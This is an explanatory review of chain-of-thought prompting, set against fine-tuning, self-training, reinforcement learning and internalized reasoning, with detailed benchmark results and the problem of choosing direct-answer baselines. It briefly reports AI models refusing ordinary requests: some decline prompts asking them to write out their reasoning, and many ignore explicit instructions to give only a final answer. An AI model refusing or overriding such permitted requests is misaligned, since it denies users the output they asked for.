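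A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Using a verifier takes a lot of training data, and with only a few training problems it did no better than fine-tuning alone. Sampling more solutions per problem raised accuracy up to about 400 solutions and lowered it beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

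These scores come from two different models, so they do not show that the cue works better than fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3 to reach 33% on GSM8K, while the 40.7% with the cue came from text-davinci-002, which had already been instruction-tuned. The cue did much less for the original GPT-3, which stayed below 20% on MultiArith even with it. GSM8K is harder than MultiArith, so the original model with the cue would almost certainly have scored well below 33% there. The 40.7% therefore also depends on fine-tuning, though on general requests rather than arithmetic problems.

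The fine-tuned models also had a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues added markers to the training solutions, and whenever a model wrote one at test time, a program filled in the result. With the cue, text-davinci-002 did the arithmetic without a calculator. The 55% result also required 100 sampled solutions per question, while the result with the cue used one.

### A large teacher and its small students

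Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, compared the cue and fine-tuning more closely by testing both on the same questions. They also used the cue to produce the training data. Their teacher model was text-davinci-002, which they list at 175 billion parameters based on an outside estimate. It answered each training question after "Let's think step by step", and they kept only the chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned small GPT-3 models, the students, to write such a chain and its answer directly after the question.

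In one version, they sampled many chains for each question (64 for MultiArith and SVAMP, 8 for the other tasks) so that the student saw several ways of solving the same problem. For comparison, they also tested the untrained student with the cue and a student trained on answers alone.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the teacher and the largest student, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues left out the many-chain version on the two largest datasets because of its cost.

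| Benchmark | Training questions | Teacher with the cue | Student with the cue | Student trained on answers only | Student trained on chains | Student trained on many chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 420 | 78.89 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 33.33 | 53.33 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 40.26 | 2.35 | 6.14 | 6.75 | – |
| SVAMP | 700 | 64.67 | 1.33 | 20.67 | 12.67 | 30.33 |
| Last letters | 350 | 56.00 | 0.00 | 32.67 | 52.67 | 62.00 |
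| Coin flip | 350 | 92.67 | 46.67 | 72.00 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 61.75 | 19.98 | 76.17 | 56.76 | – |

For the student model, every kind of fine-tuning beat the cue on all six benchmarks. With the cue, the student scored 5% or less on benchmarks whose answers were numbers or strings of letters, and did no better than guessing on coin flips and CommonsenseQA.

On the symbolic puzzles, the trained student matched a teacher about 26 times its size. After training on many chains, it solved all 150 coin puzzles, while the teacher solved 139. On the last-letter puzzles, it solved 93 of 150 and the teacher solved 84, a difference that could be due to chance.

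However, students can solve the coin puzzles without written steps. Those with 0.3 and 1.3 billion parameters scored 100% after training on answers alone, so the larger student's 72% is probably due to its training settings. The 350 training questions cover the 16 possible patterns of flips many times over, so a model can learn the answers without learning to track the coin. Ho and colleagues tested the students only on puzzles of the same length they were trained on, so their results do not show how the students would do with a fifth turn.

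No student came close to the teacher on the arithmetic benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that many of the students' errors were in calculation. In one problem, a student correctly restated that a park has 33 walnut trees and workers plant 44 more, but then answered 83 instead of 77. This fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that models have more trouble carrying out a calculation than setting it up.

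On SVAMP, training on one chain per question gave a lower score than training on answers alone. Many SVAMP problems take a single calculation, so a chain may add little except more chances for the student to make a mistake. Training on many chains more than doubled the score, and Ho and colleagues report that it mainly reduced misunderstandings of the question.

Part of the gain on MultiArith came from familiar phrasing. Many of its problems share a template, and a random split puts problems from the same template into both the training and test sets. When Ho and colleagues kept all problems from a template on the same side of the split, the student's accuracy with one chain per question fell from 34.44% to 21.39%. (The first figure differs slightly from the table because this test used a shorter limit on replies.) The lower figure is still far above the 5% the student got with the cue.

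On CommonsenseQA, training on answers alone worked best, and the student beat the teacher by more than 14 points. The student also beat the teacher on StrategyQA, 65.21% to 53.57%. Ho and colleagues note that the expected answer on CommonsenseQA is often subjective. A model can learn from thousands of training answers which of several reasonable options the question writers tended to choose, but a cue cannot convey that.

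Ho and colleagues checked the teacher's chains for date questions by hand and found reasoning errors in 27.6% of those with correct answers. The student scored 60.36% when trained on all 170 chains with correct answers, 54.95% when trained on only the 123 sound ones, and 50.45% when trained on 123 picked at random. Sound chains therefore seem to help, but so does having more chains. The test had only 111 questions, so the first two scores differ by six questions and the last two by five.

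### Learning from the model's own correct answers

A model can also write its own chains of thought for fine-tuning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They prompted it with about ten worked examples to answer thousands of training questions, then fine-tuned it on the chains that reached the right answer. They repeated this with each improved model, always restarting the fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

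This loop stops improving once the model solves no new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint for each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then added this reasoning to the training data without the hint.

Three studies trained models of about the same size on GSM8K, which makes it possible to compare where the written steps came from.

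| Study | Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on written steps | Who wrote the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 billion | 5.2 | 20.6 | People |
| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.8 | 10.7 | The model itself |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 6.14 | 6.75 | text-davinci-002 with the cue |

The answer-only scores agree closely, so training on answers alone does little for multi-step problems in models of this size. The scores with written steps differ much more. Cobbe and colleagues had a human solution to every training problem, as well as the calculator. Ho and colleagues' teacher model solved only about 40% of GSM8K problems with the cue, so its students trained on roughly 3,000 of the 7,473 problems, with one chain per problem. Zelikman and colleagues trained on 28.7% of the problems in their final round. Because the data and tools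 differ so much, the table cannot show which source of steps is best.

The results on CommonsenseQA conflict. Zelikman and colleagues got 60.0% from answer-only training and 72.5% from training on the model's own chains, while Ho and colleagues got 76.17% from answers and 56.76% from the teacher's chains. The two answer-only scores are 16 points apart on nearly identical tasks, so the training settings must matter a lot. Zelikman and colleagues repeated their training many times and kept worked examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy. Written steps may therefore still help with commonsense questions after training, though they have not clearly beaten a well-trained answer-only model.

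The method works only if the model can solve some questions at the start, and GPT-2 could not do so even for addition. On yes-or-no questions, many bad chains reach the right answer by luck and end up in the training data. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses this method as its main baseline, reports that the method often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, it tries to increase the expected number of correct answers:

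J = Σ<sub>i</sub> E[1(Y<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>)]

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer to question i, Y<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer after its sampled reasoning, and E is the average over the reasoning chains it might write. A wrong answer contributes zero, so discarding wrong chains has the same effect as giving them no reward.

### Reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this idea to a much larger model. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning and did not train it on human solutions first, because it suspected that these would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

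For each question, the model wrote 16 replies, and the training compared each reply's reward r<sub>i</sub> with those of the other replies to the same question:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 replies are correct and that, ignoring formatting, a correct reply earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct reply gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reply is average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

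During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over sampled replies raised it to 86.7%. The replies also grew much longer. Every training prompt instructed the model to reason before answering, so 15.6% is roughly the model's accuracy with such an instruction before training. This is a better comparison than the GSM8K scores because the model and the kind of prompt stayed the same.

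Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly selects among solutions the model could already write. They studied four pairs of models, each made up of an original and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The original solved MATH-500 problems, and at each token they recorded what the trained version would have written. The two disagreed on 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens. The trained version's choice was nearly always among the original's five most likely tokens, and the disagreements clustered where the original was most uncertain.

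They then replaced the original model's token with the trained version's choice wherever the two differed. Accuracy matched the trained version exactly, as it had to, because under greedy decoding this procedure reproduces the trained version's text. Their control is more informative, since replacing tokens with random alternatives gave no improvement, so the particular choice at these few points clearly matters.

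Stronger evidence comes from a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues picked problems that the original model solved on some attempts and failed on others. They then trained the model, at the tokens where it was most uncertain, to favour choices that had led to correct answers over those that had led to wrong ones. This matched or beat reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks after minutes of training on one GPU.

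If they are right, training and the cue work similarly. The cue makes the model start a kind of answer that it can already produce, and training makes it choose better at later points in that answer. But the models in their study have at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the training runs was on the scale of DeepSeek's, so their result does not show that such a small correction could produce a 62-point rise on AIME.

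DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated by its finished model, and reports that they outperformed their instruction-tuned counterparts. This is close to Ho and colleagues' method, except that the chains came from a model trained to reason instead of one given the cue.

### Training a model to do the steps internally

All of these methods except answer-only training produce models that write long replies. Another approach is to fine-tune a model on written steps and then remove them, so that the model carries out the steps inside its layers. Deng, Choi and Shieber proposed this in 2024 and called it implicit chain of thought. Their method removes a few steps at a time.

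Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this can work on a parity problem much like the coin puzzle. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model has to learn from examples which k values count. With too few hints about intermediate results, the usual training methods need an impractical number of examples to solve this problem.

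They arrange the calculation as a tree. In the earlier coin puzzle, Nina, Omar and Pavel flip the coin and Ruth does not. If flipping counts as −1 and not flipping as 1, Nina and Omar give (−1) × (−1) = 1, and Ruth and Pavel give 1 × (−1) = −1. Multiplying the two results gives −1, so the coin ends up tails. Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so 16 values take four levels.

To learn to multiply k out of n values, the model first trains with all the intermediate products visible. In each later stage, Huang and colleagues hide one more level, and one more layer of the network learns to compute it. After log<sub>2</sub> k stages, the model gives the answer in a single pass, and the number of training examples needed grows only slightly faster than n². Removing the steps one at a time would take k − 1 stages, or 15 instead of 4 for 16 values. In their experiment, a four-layer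 network learned to multiply 16 values out of 30 with 100% accuracy.

The proof depends on heavy simplification. Huang and colleagues set in advance which layer works on which level of the tree, restricted which tokens each position can attend to, and fixed part of the network instead of training it. The model learns which values to combine, but the structure of the calculation is built in. The result shows that training can teach the layers to carry out steps that were previously written out when the network suits the problem, but not that an ordinary language model could do the same with a GSM8K problem.

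### Cost, generality and longer problems

The cue requires no training but makes every reply longer. Fine-tuning takes compute up front and allows shorter replies, so it saves compute overall only if the model answers enough questions. Published figures for the cost of fine-tuning vary enormously.

| Method | Data for the task | Reported cost of training | Does the model still write the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
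| The cue | None | None | Yes |
| Chains from a large teacher (Ho and colleagues) | 258 to 10,000 questions per task | $1,981 for all experiments | Yes |
| Choices at uncertain tokens (Akgül and colleagues) | Tens of problems | Minutes on one GPU | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on a very large model (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Large sets of checkable problems | 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 | Yes |
| Internal steps (Huang and colleagues) | Questions with every step shown | Not reported | No |

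Ho and colleagues spent $1,981 on twelve tasks and all preliminary experiments, most of it on the teacher's replies. At the $0.02 per thousand tokens they paid, the same money would have bought about 99 million tokens, enough for the teacher to answer roughly 500,000 questions directly at 200 tokens each. A small student is cheaper to run, but for someone with a few thousand questions, using the cue on a large model would have been cheaper overall and, on arithmetic, more accurate.

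Generating extra chains is much cheaper than collecting questions. Ho and colleagues estimate that writing one question and its answer costs at least $0.67, so the 420 training questions for MultiArith would cost about $280 or more. Generating 64 chains per question, of at most 128 tokens each, would add at most about $69 for the written reasoning. They used the cue because worked examples in the teacher's prompt would have made each chain about eight times as expensive.

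Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than fine-tuning on written solutions because the model has to generate many attempts at each question. *Glasseek* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model both ways and used about 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning, more than six times as much. Its task was searching for information, so the ratio may differ for mathematics. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure is based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excludes the cost of pretraining the model.

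The cue is the most general of these methods, since the same sentence works on any task where written steps help. Ho and colleagues trained a separate student model for each benchmark. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer. The resulting model was limited at writing and open-ended questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The company added more rounds of training to fix these problems.

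Some fine-tuned models can also solve problems longer than those they trained on. Zelikman and colleagues found that their model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums although it had seen none in training, and Nye and colleagues had earlier found similar transfer with scratchpads. On sums of the lengths it had trained on, Zelikman and colleagues' model reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for one trained on answers alone. Before fine-tuning, it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums when prompted with worked examples, so prompting was no alternative for a model of this size.

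Internal steps should transfer less well to longer problems. The network that Huang and colleagues trained needs one layer for each level of the tree, so four layers can combine 16 values, but 32 would need a fifth layer and another stage of training. A model that writes out its steps can write more of them. This approach fell short on the long last-letter puzzles and on Tong and Çakar's logic problems, but it worked for Qwen3-8B on coin puzzles of up to 50 turns.

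## Does the cue still help models that reason without being asked?

The cue adds little if a model already writes out its reasoning. On arithmetic, it still helps a lot compared with making the model answer directly, but it has become hard to get models to do that. Many instruction-tuned models show their working unless the prompt forbids it, and sometimes even then. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering by default, because developers train them to. The measured gain therefore depends on how the researcher obtained the direct answers.

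### Steps nobody asked for

In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues measured how often models reason in writing without being asked, which they call spontaneous reasoning. They gave GSM8K questions to 29 open instruction-tuned models. When the prompt did not mention showing work, nearly every reply ran past 16 tokens, although a bare answer takes about three. These models therefore usually write out their steps for a word problem without the cue.

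When the prompt was changed to "Give only the final answer, without any working," an average of 43% of replies to GSM8K questions were still long, as were 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the GSM8K replies were long.

A long reply can be padding, so a language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled 2,525 of the replies by whether they contained a step towards the answer that the question did not state. It found such a step in at most 1% of the short replies, but in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Two people labelled 150 of the same replies, and the model's labels matched each person's about as often as the two people's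 labels matched each other.

The models also ignored the request more often on harder questions, where reasoning would help most. Ariel and colleagues measured difficulty by how often other models got a question wrong when they had to answer at once. On both mathematics benchmarks, the odds of a long reply rose by about 11% for every ten-point increase in difficulty.

### Requested and forced answers

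Researchers can use two baselines. The requested baseline is a model's accuracy when the prompt asks for only the final answer, a request the model may ignore. The forced baseline is its accuracy when the researcher starts the answer in the model's reply and cuts the reply off a few tokens later. Ariel and colleagues opened the answer box for the model and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

One MATH-500 question asks, in effect, what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When one Qwen3 model was asked to give only the final answer (the requested baseline), it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then correctly answered 3/2. When the researchers started the answer box for it (the forced baseline), it wrote the whole calculation, 10 × 3/2, instead of the multiplier, and got the question wrong. With the cue, it reasoned at greater length and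 answered correctly. On this question, the cue therefore improved on the forced baseline but not on the requested one.

Most published gains are measured against baselines in which the model was free to reason. Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 comparisons with a direct-answer baseline constrained the answer. In the others, the model may have reasoned in the baseline too, so the comparison may not be between reasoning and no reasoning. The 2022 baseline by Kojima and colleagues partly constrained the answer, because their trigger started it but left the model room to continue. Sprague and colleagues did not force direct answers, but they checked that the answers came early in the replies.

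### The corrected gain

Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models (28 on BIG-Bench Hard) in three conditions, with the cue and under both baselines. The models have up to 35 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They repeated each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one prompt. They set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished analysing the other three. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

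On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with the cue on the same questions. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions. Requested answers therefore behave much like a chain of thought when they are long and much like forced answers when they are short.

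This leads to a simple correction. Let w be the share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, C its accuracy with the cue, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. If long answers score like those with the cue and short ones like forced answers, then

R ≈ w · C + (1 − w) · F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

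The right-hand side is the corrected gain. If a model never reasons when asked for a bare answer, w is 0 and the two baselines give the same gain. If it always reasons, w is 1 and the cue appears to add nothing.

Ariel and colleagues applied this correction to Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, 79% of the model's answers in the requested baseline were long. The cue raised accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Reasoning in the requested baseline thus accounts for most of the difference between the two measured gains.

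The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. With all models pooled, the long requested answers on MATH-500 closed about 70% of the gap between forced answers and answers with the cue. Length is also an imperfect sign of reasoning, as the padded replies show. However, calculating w requires only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key.

### Which models gain most?

The choice of baseline can change which of two models gains more from the cue. Suppose both models score 50% when forced to answer at once, and the cue raises the first to 90% and the second to 80%. The first gains 40 points and the second gains 30. Now suppose the first model writes out steps for 75% of its requested answers and the second never does. By the formula, the first gains only 10 points over its requested baseline, while the second still gains 30.

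Reversals like this were common. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that switching the baseline changed which one gained more in about one pair in five. The share ranged from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500, with GSM8K in between. On MATH-500, the gains differed by more than five points under both baselines in 314 of the 406 pairs, and 50 of those pairs still changed order. Switching the prompt template while keeping the baseline fixed changed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs.

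The corrected gain removed much of the ranking error on the math benchmarks. Compared with the ranking by requested gain, the forced gain put 84 pairs of models in the wrong order on MATH-500, and the corrected gain put 24 in the wrong order. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48. The correction failed on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names, so a long reply may contain no reasoning. The cue also had little effect there, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder the models.

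These reversals matter to anyone who can allow long replies from only some models. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that gives the cue to the third of its models with the largest gains and runs them all with a request for the final answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing by forced gains lost 13.2 points of gain per chosen model compared with the best possible choice. Multiplying each gain by 1 − w before choosing cut the loss to 0.8 points. A team that does not know how it will run its models can measure half of a trial under each baseline. On GSM8K, this kept the worse of the two possible losses to 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better single-baseline trial.

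### Earlier findings under both baselines

Support for the 2022 claim that larger models gain more from the cue also depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested the claim on eight model series, each made up of several sizes of model from one developer and generation. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced one. The counts were six and eight on BIG-Bench Hard, and four and three on GSM8K, where the claim had weak support under either baseline.

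The gain from written steps is more clearly related to a model's strength than to its size. On MATH-500, each additional point of forced accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain over the forced baseline. With requested accuracy and the requested baseline, the increase was only 0.03 points. Stronger models benefit more from written steps on these problems, but the difference nearly disappears when gains are measured against the requested baseline.

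The choice of baseline even reversed the measured effect of few-shot examples. Few-shot prompts with bare answers had helped text-davinci-002 a little in 2022. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before each GSM8K question, average accuracy fell by 5.67 points for requested answers but rose by 2.87 points for forced ones. The examples showed the models what a bare answer looks like, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The loss in the requested condition therefore came largely from suppressing reasoning, and it is weak evidence about whether examples help a model that answers at once.

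### What the cue adds to large models

Ariel and colleagues also tested six larger open models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent for the four with at least 70 billion parameters, and for Qwen4-Max. The Qwen4-Max figures come from 100 questions and count only answers in the required box, while the others cover the full test set and accept correct answers in other formats.

| Model | Long requested answers | Requested answer | Forced answer | With the cue | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
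|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.3 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 45.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 9.7 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen4-Max | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

The four open models still gained 26 to 61 points, so written steps remain useful on grade-school arithmetic compared with a bare answer. Mistral Large 3 almost always gave a bare answer when asked for one, and its two gains are nearly equal. Llama 3.1 70B often wrote more than the bare answer, and its gains differ by about 22 points.

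Qwen4-Max gained little on GSM8K because it could already solve about nine in ten of the problems within 16 tokens. GPT-4o solved 58.8% directly in the 2024 tests by Sprague and colleagues. Some of Qwen4-Max's direct answers may be memorized, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points over its forced answers on the harder MATH-500 problems, where it had more room to improve.

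Forcing an answer can distort the baseline too. When asked for the answer, Qwen3.5-122B almost never wrote a long reply, yet it scored 11 points higher when the researchers started the reply for it. Starting the reply evidently did more than prevent reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller relative, had a similar gap on MATH-500, scoring 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers opened the answer box for it. Cutting a reply short can also lower a score if the model needs more than a few tokens to state its answer.

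The right baseline therefore depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should compare the cue with that request to see what the cue adds in practice. A researcher measuring how much written reasoning contributes needs something closer to the forced baseline, although starting the reply for the model may change the answer in other ways. The forced baseline is also less sensitive to wording. Across six versions of the request on GSM8K, average accuracy with the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%, while accuracy with the request alone rose and fell with the share of long replies.

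The experiment has other limits. All the questions were in English, and all the answers had to be boxed. The 29-model panel stopped at 35 billion parameters, and too few larger models were tested to show a trend. Ariel and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, though sampling barely changed the results for the five models they retested on MATH-500.

### The Wharton tests

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked whether the cue improves answers enough to justify the extra response time. They tested models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not on grade-school arithmetic.

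Eight models answered each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt was "Think step by step." and another was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." A third condition added no instruction and dropped the required answer format, so the models could reply in any format.

Five of the models were not reasoning models. Among these, the cue improved average accuracy over the direct prompt most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%). The 4.4% gain for GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored near chance on GPQA with or without the cue, so the Wharton result adds to the suspicion that something went wrong in those tests.

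The cue also made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1%, GPT-4o did not change significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% worse. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the cue can help with hard questions while causing occasional errors on easy ones.

Rare mistakes lower this measure sharply. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. At 95%, the chance is only 28%. A cue that causes a few mistakes on easy questions can therefore lower perfect accuracy a great deal, even if it raises the average by helping with hard ones. Someone who asks a question once cares about the average, while a company that automates the same task thousands of times may care more about consistency.

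The cue did much less for the three reasoning models. Average accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in all 25 trials also fell, by 13.1%. The three models took 20% to 80% longer to reply, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. The cue slowed the other five models by 35% to 600%, but their accuracy improved more.

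The cue had little effect on reasoning models because they already reason internally before they reply, and the direct prompt probably removed only the visible explanation. Meincke and colleagues report that the cue also had little effect on ordinary models that wrote short steps by default, as many did under the third condition.

The Wharton tests are still the most direct evidence on whether the cue helps reasoning models, but they cover three models from early 2025 and one science benchmark. Ariel and colleagues did not test the cue with a model's reasoning mode on.

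### Skipping the thinking stage

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long search, with false starts and checks, between special markers, and then write a shorter solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested skipping the search. They replaced it with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and let the model continue from there.

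The main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on replies from DeepSeek-R1. The seven test sets contained competition mathematics, programming and formal proof problems. On the two sets of formal proofs, the model did about as well without the thinking stage and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, a single reply was less accurate without that stage.

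The results changed when both versions used the same number of tokens. At about 700 tokens per reply, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking stage and 28.9% with it on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. At around 3,500 tokens, it scored higher with the thinking stage when it gave a single reply.

The comparison at 700 tokens puts the thinking version at a disadvantage. When the tokens ran out, Ma and colleagues forced the model to give a final answer, often before it had finished its search. A model that skips the search can use the same 700 tokens to write a complete solution. The result shows that short solutions work better under a small token limit, but it doesn't show that the search is useless.

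Skipping the search looked best when the model could try several times. Ma and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k replies is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k wrong replies) / (ways to pick any k replies)

If 16 of 64 sampled replies to a problem are correct, one reply has a 25% chance of being right, and four replies have a 69% chance of including a right one. At equal token use, the version without thinking generally scored higher when more than one reply was allowed. But a user needs some way to recognise the correct reply. A computer can check formal proofs, and there the method took a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens. For ordinary mathematics, Ma and colleagues chose the reply in which the model was most confident. On a set of olympiad problems, this was more accurate than one long reply and nine times faster.

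After the skipped stage, the model still wrote a step-by-step solution in each of these replies instead of answering directly, much as an ordinary model does after the cue. The results therefore show that a reasoning model can often do without its long search when it still writes out the steps.

Ariel and colleagues made a related comparison on eight models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With the mode off and the cue in the prompt, the models averaged 95.5% on GSM8K and 90.2% on MATH-500. With the mode on, they averaged 84.6% and 85.5%, mainly because more than a tenth of the replies hit a limit of 30,720 tokens and counted as wrong. In reasoning mode, models that rarely hit the limit scored nearly as well as they did with the cue on GSM8K, and better on MATH-500. Seven of the eight models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, so other developers' models may differ. On grade-school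 problems, these models scored at least as well with the 2022 cue as in reasoning mode, with replies of at most 3,072 tokens.

### What developers recommend

Developers used to recommend the cue. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Prompt engineering* listed "Think step-by-step" as the basic way to get a chain of thought, but noted that the phrase gives the model no guidance on how to think.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its 2026 models, describes asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when built-in thinking is off. Anthropic warns that some models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. It also reports that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a detailed plan written by a person. A short, general phrase is therefore still useful, but it now steers reasoning the model does anyway.

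OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the generation of o3 and o4-mini, calls the cue unnecessary for reasoning models and warns that it can sometimes hinder them, but gives no measurements. The Wharton results for o3-mini and o4-mini fit the first claim better than the second, since both models improved slightly, though they replied more slowly.

Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a general instruction and adding explicit steps only if the result falls short. The steps are specific to a task, such as summarizing an article before translating the summary, so the advice has little bearing on the cue.

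### When a direct answer is no longer available

Developers have also been removing the settings that researchers need to get a direct answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets the amount of reasoning to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists some smaller or older models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as still accepting that setting. Google does not let users turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro and has dropped the lowest thinking level, "minimal", from its Gemini 4 models.

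Neither baseline can be run on Anthropic's newest models the way Ariel and colleagues ran it. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, among others. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's service has also rejected requests in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, so researchers cannot force a direct answer that way. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and the company advises lowering the effort setting instead.

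Hidden reasoning creates a further problem for w. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and then give the user a three-token answer, so the length of the visible reply no longer shows whether it reasoned. OpenAI hides the reasoning but reports how many tokens it took and charges for them, so researchers could count those tokens instead. Ariel and colleagues checked Qwen4-Max in a similar way and found that Alibaba billed no reasoning tokens while reasoning mode was off.

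### The cue in evaluation and training

Researchers still use the cue as a standard instruction. In 2026, Ariel and colleagues used the exact 2022 wording, "Let's think step by step," for their chain-of-thought condition. Others, such as Struppek and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, use a similar instruction that also asks for a boxed answer. Even when a model would reason without it, the instruction makes the test condition explicit and keeps the steps in the visible reply.

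A similar instruction appears in training, as in the prompts for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. This probably helps explain why a model trained this way no longer needs users to give it.

The exact wording of the cue matters much less now than it did for text-davinci-002. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions and found that switching between them changed which of two models gained more in only about 2% of pairs on GSM8K and MATH-500. Changing the wording of the request for a bare answer did so in 13% of pairs on GSM8K and 9% on MATH-500. They recommend that anyone reporting a gain state how the direct answer was obtained and give each model's w.
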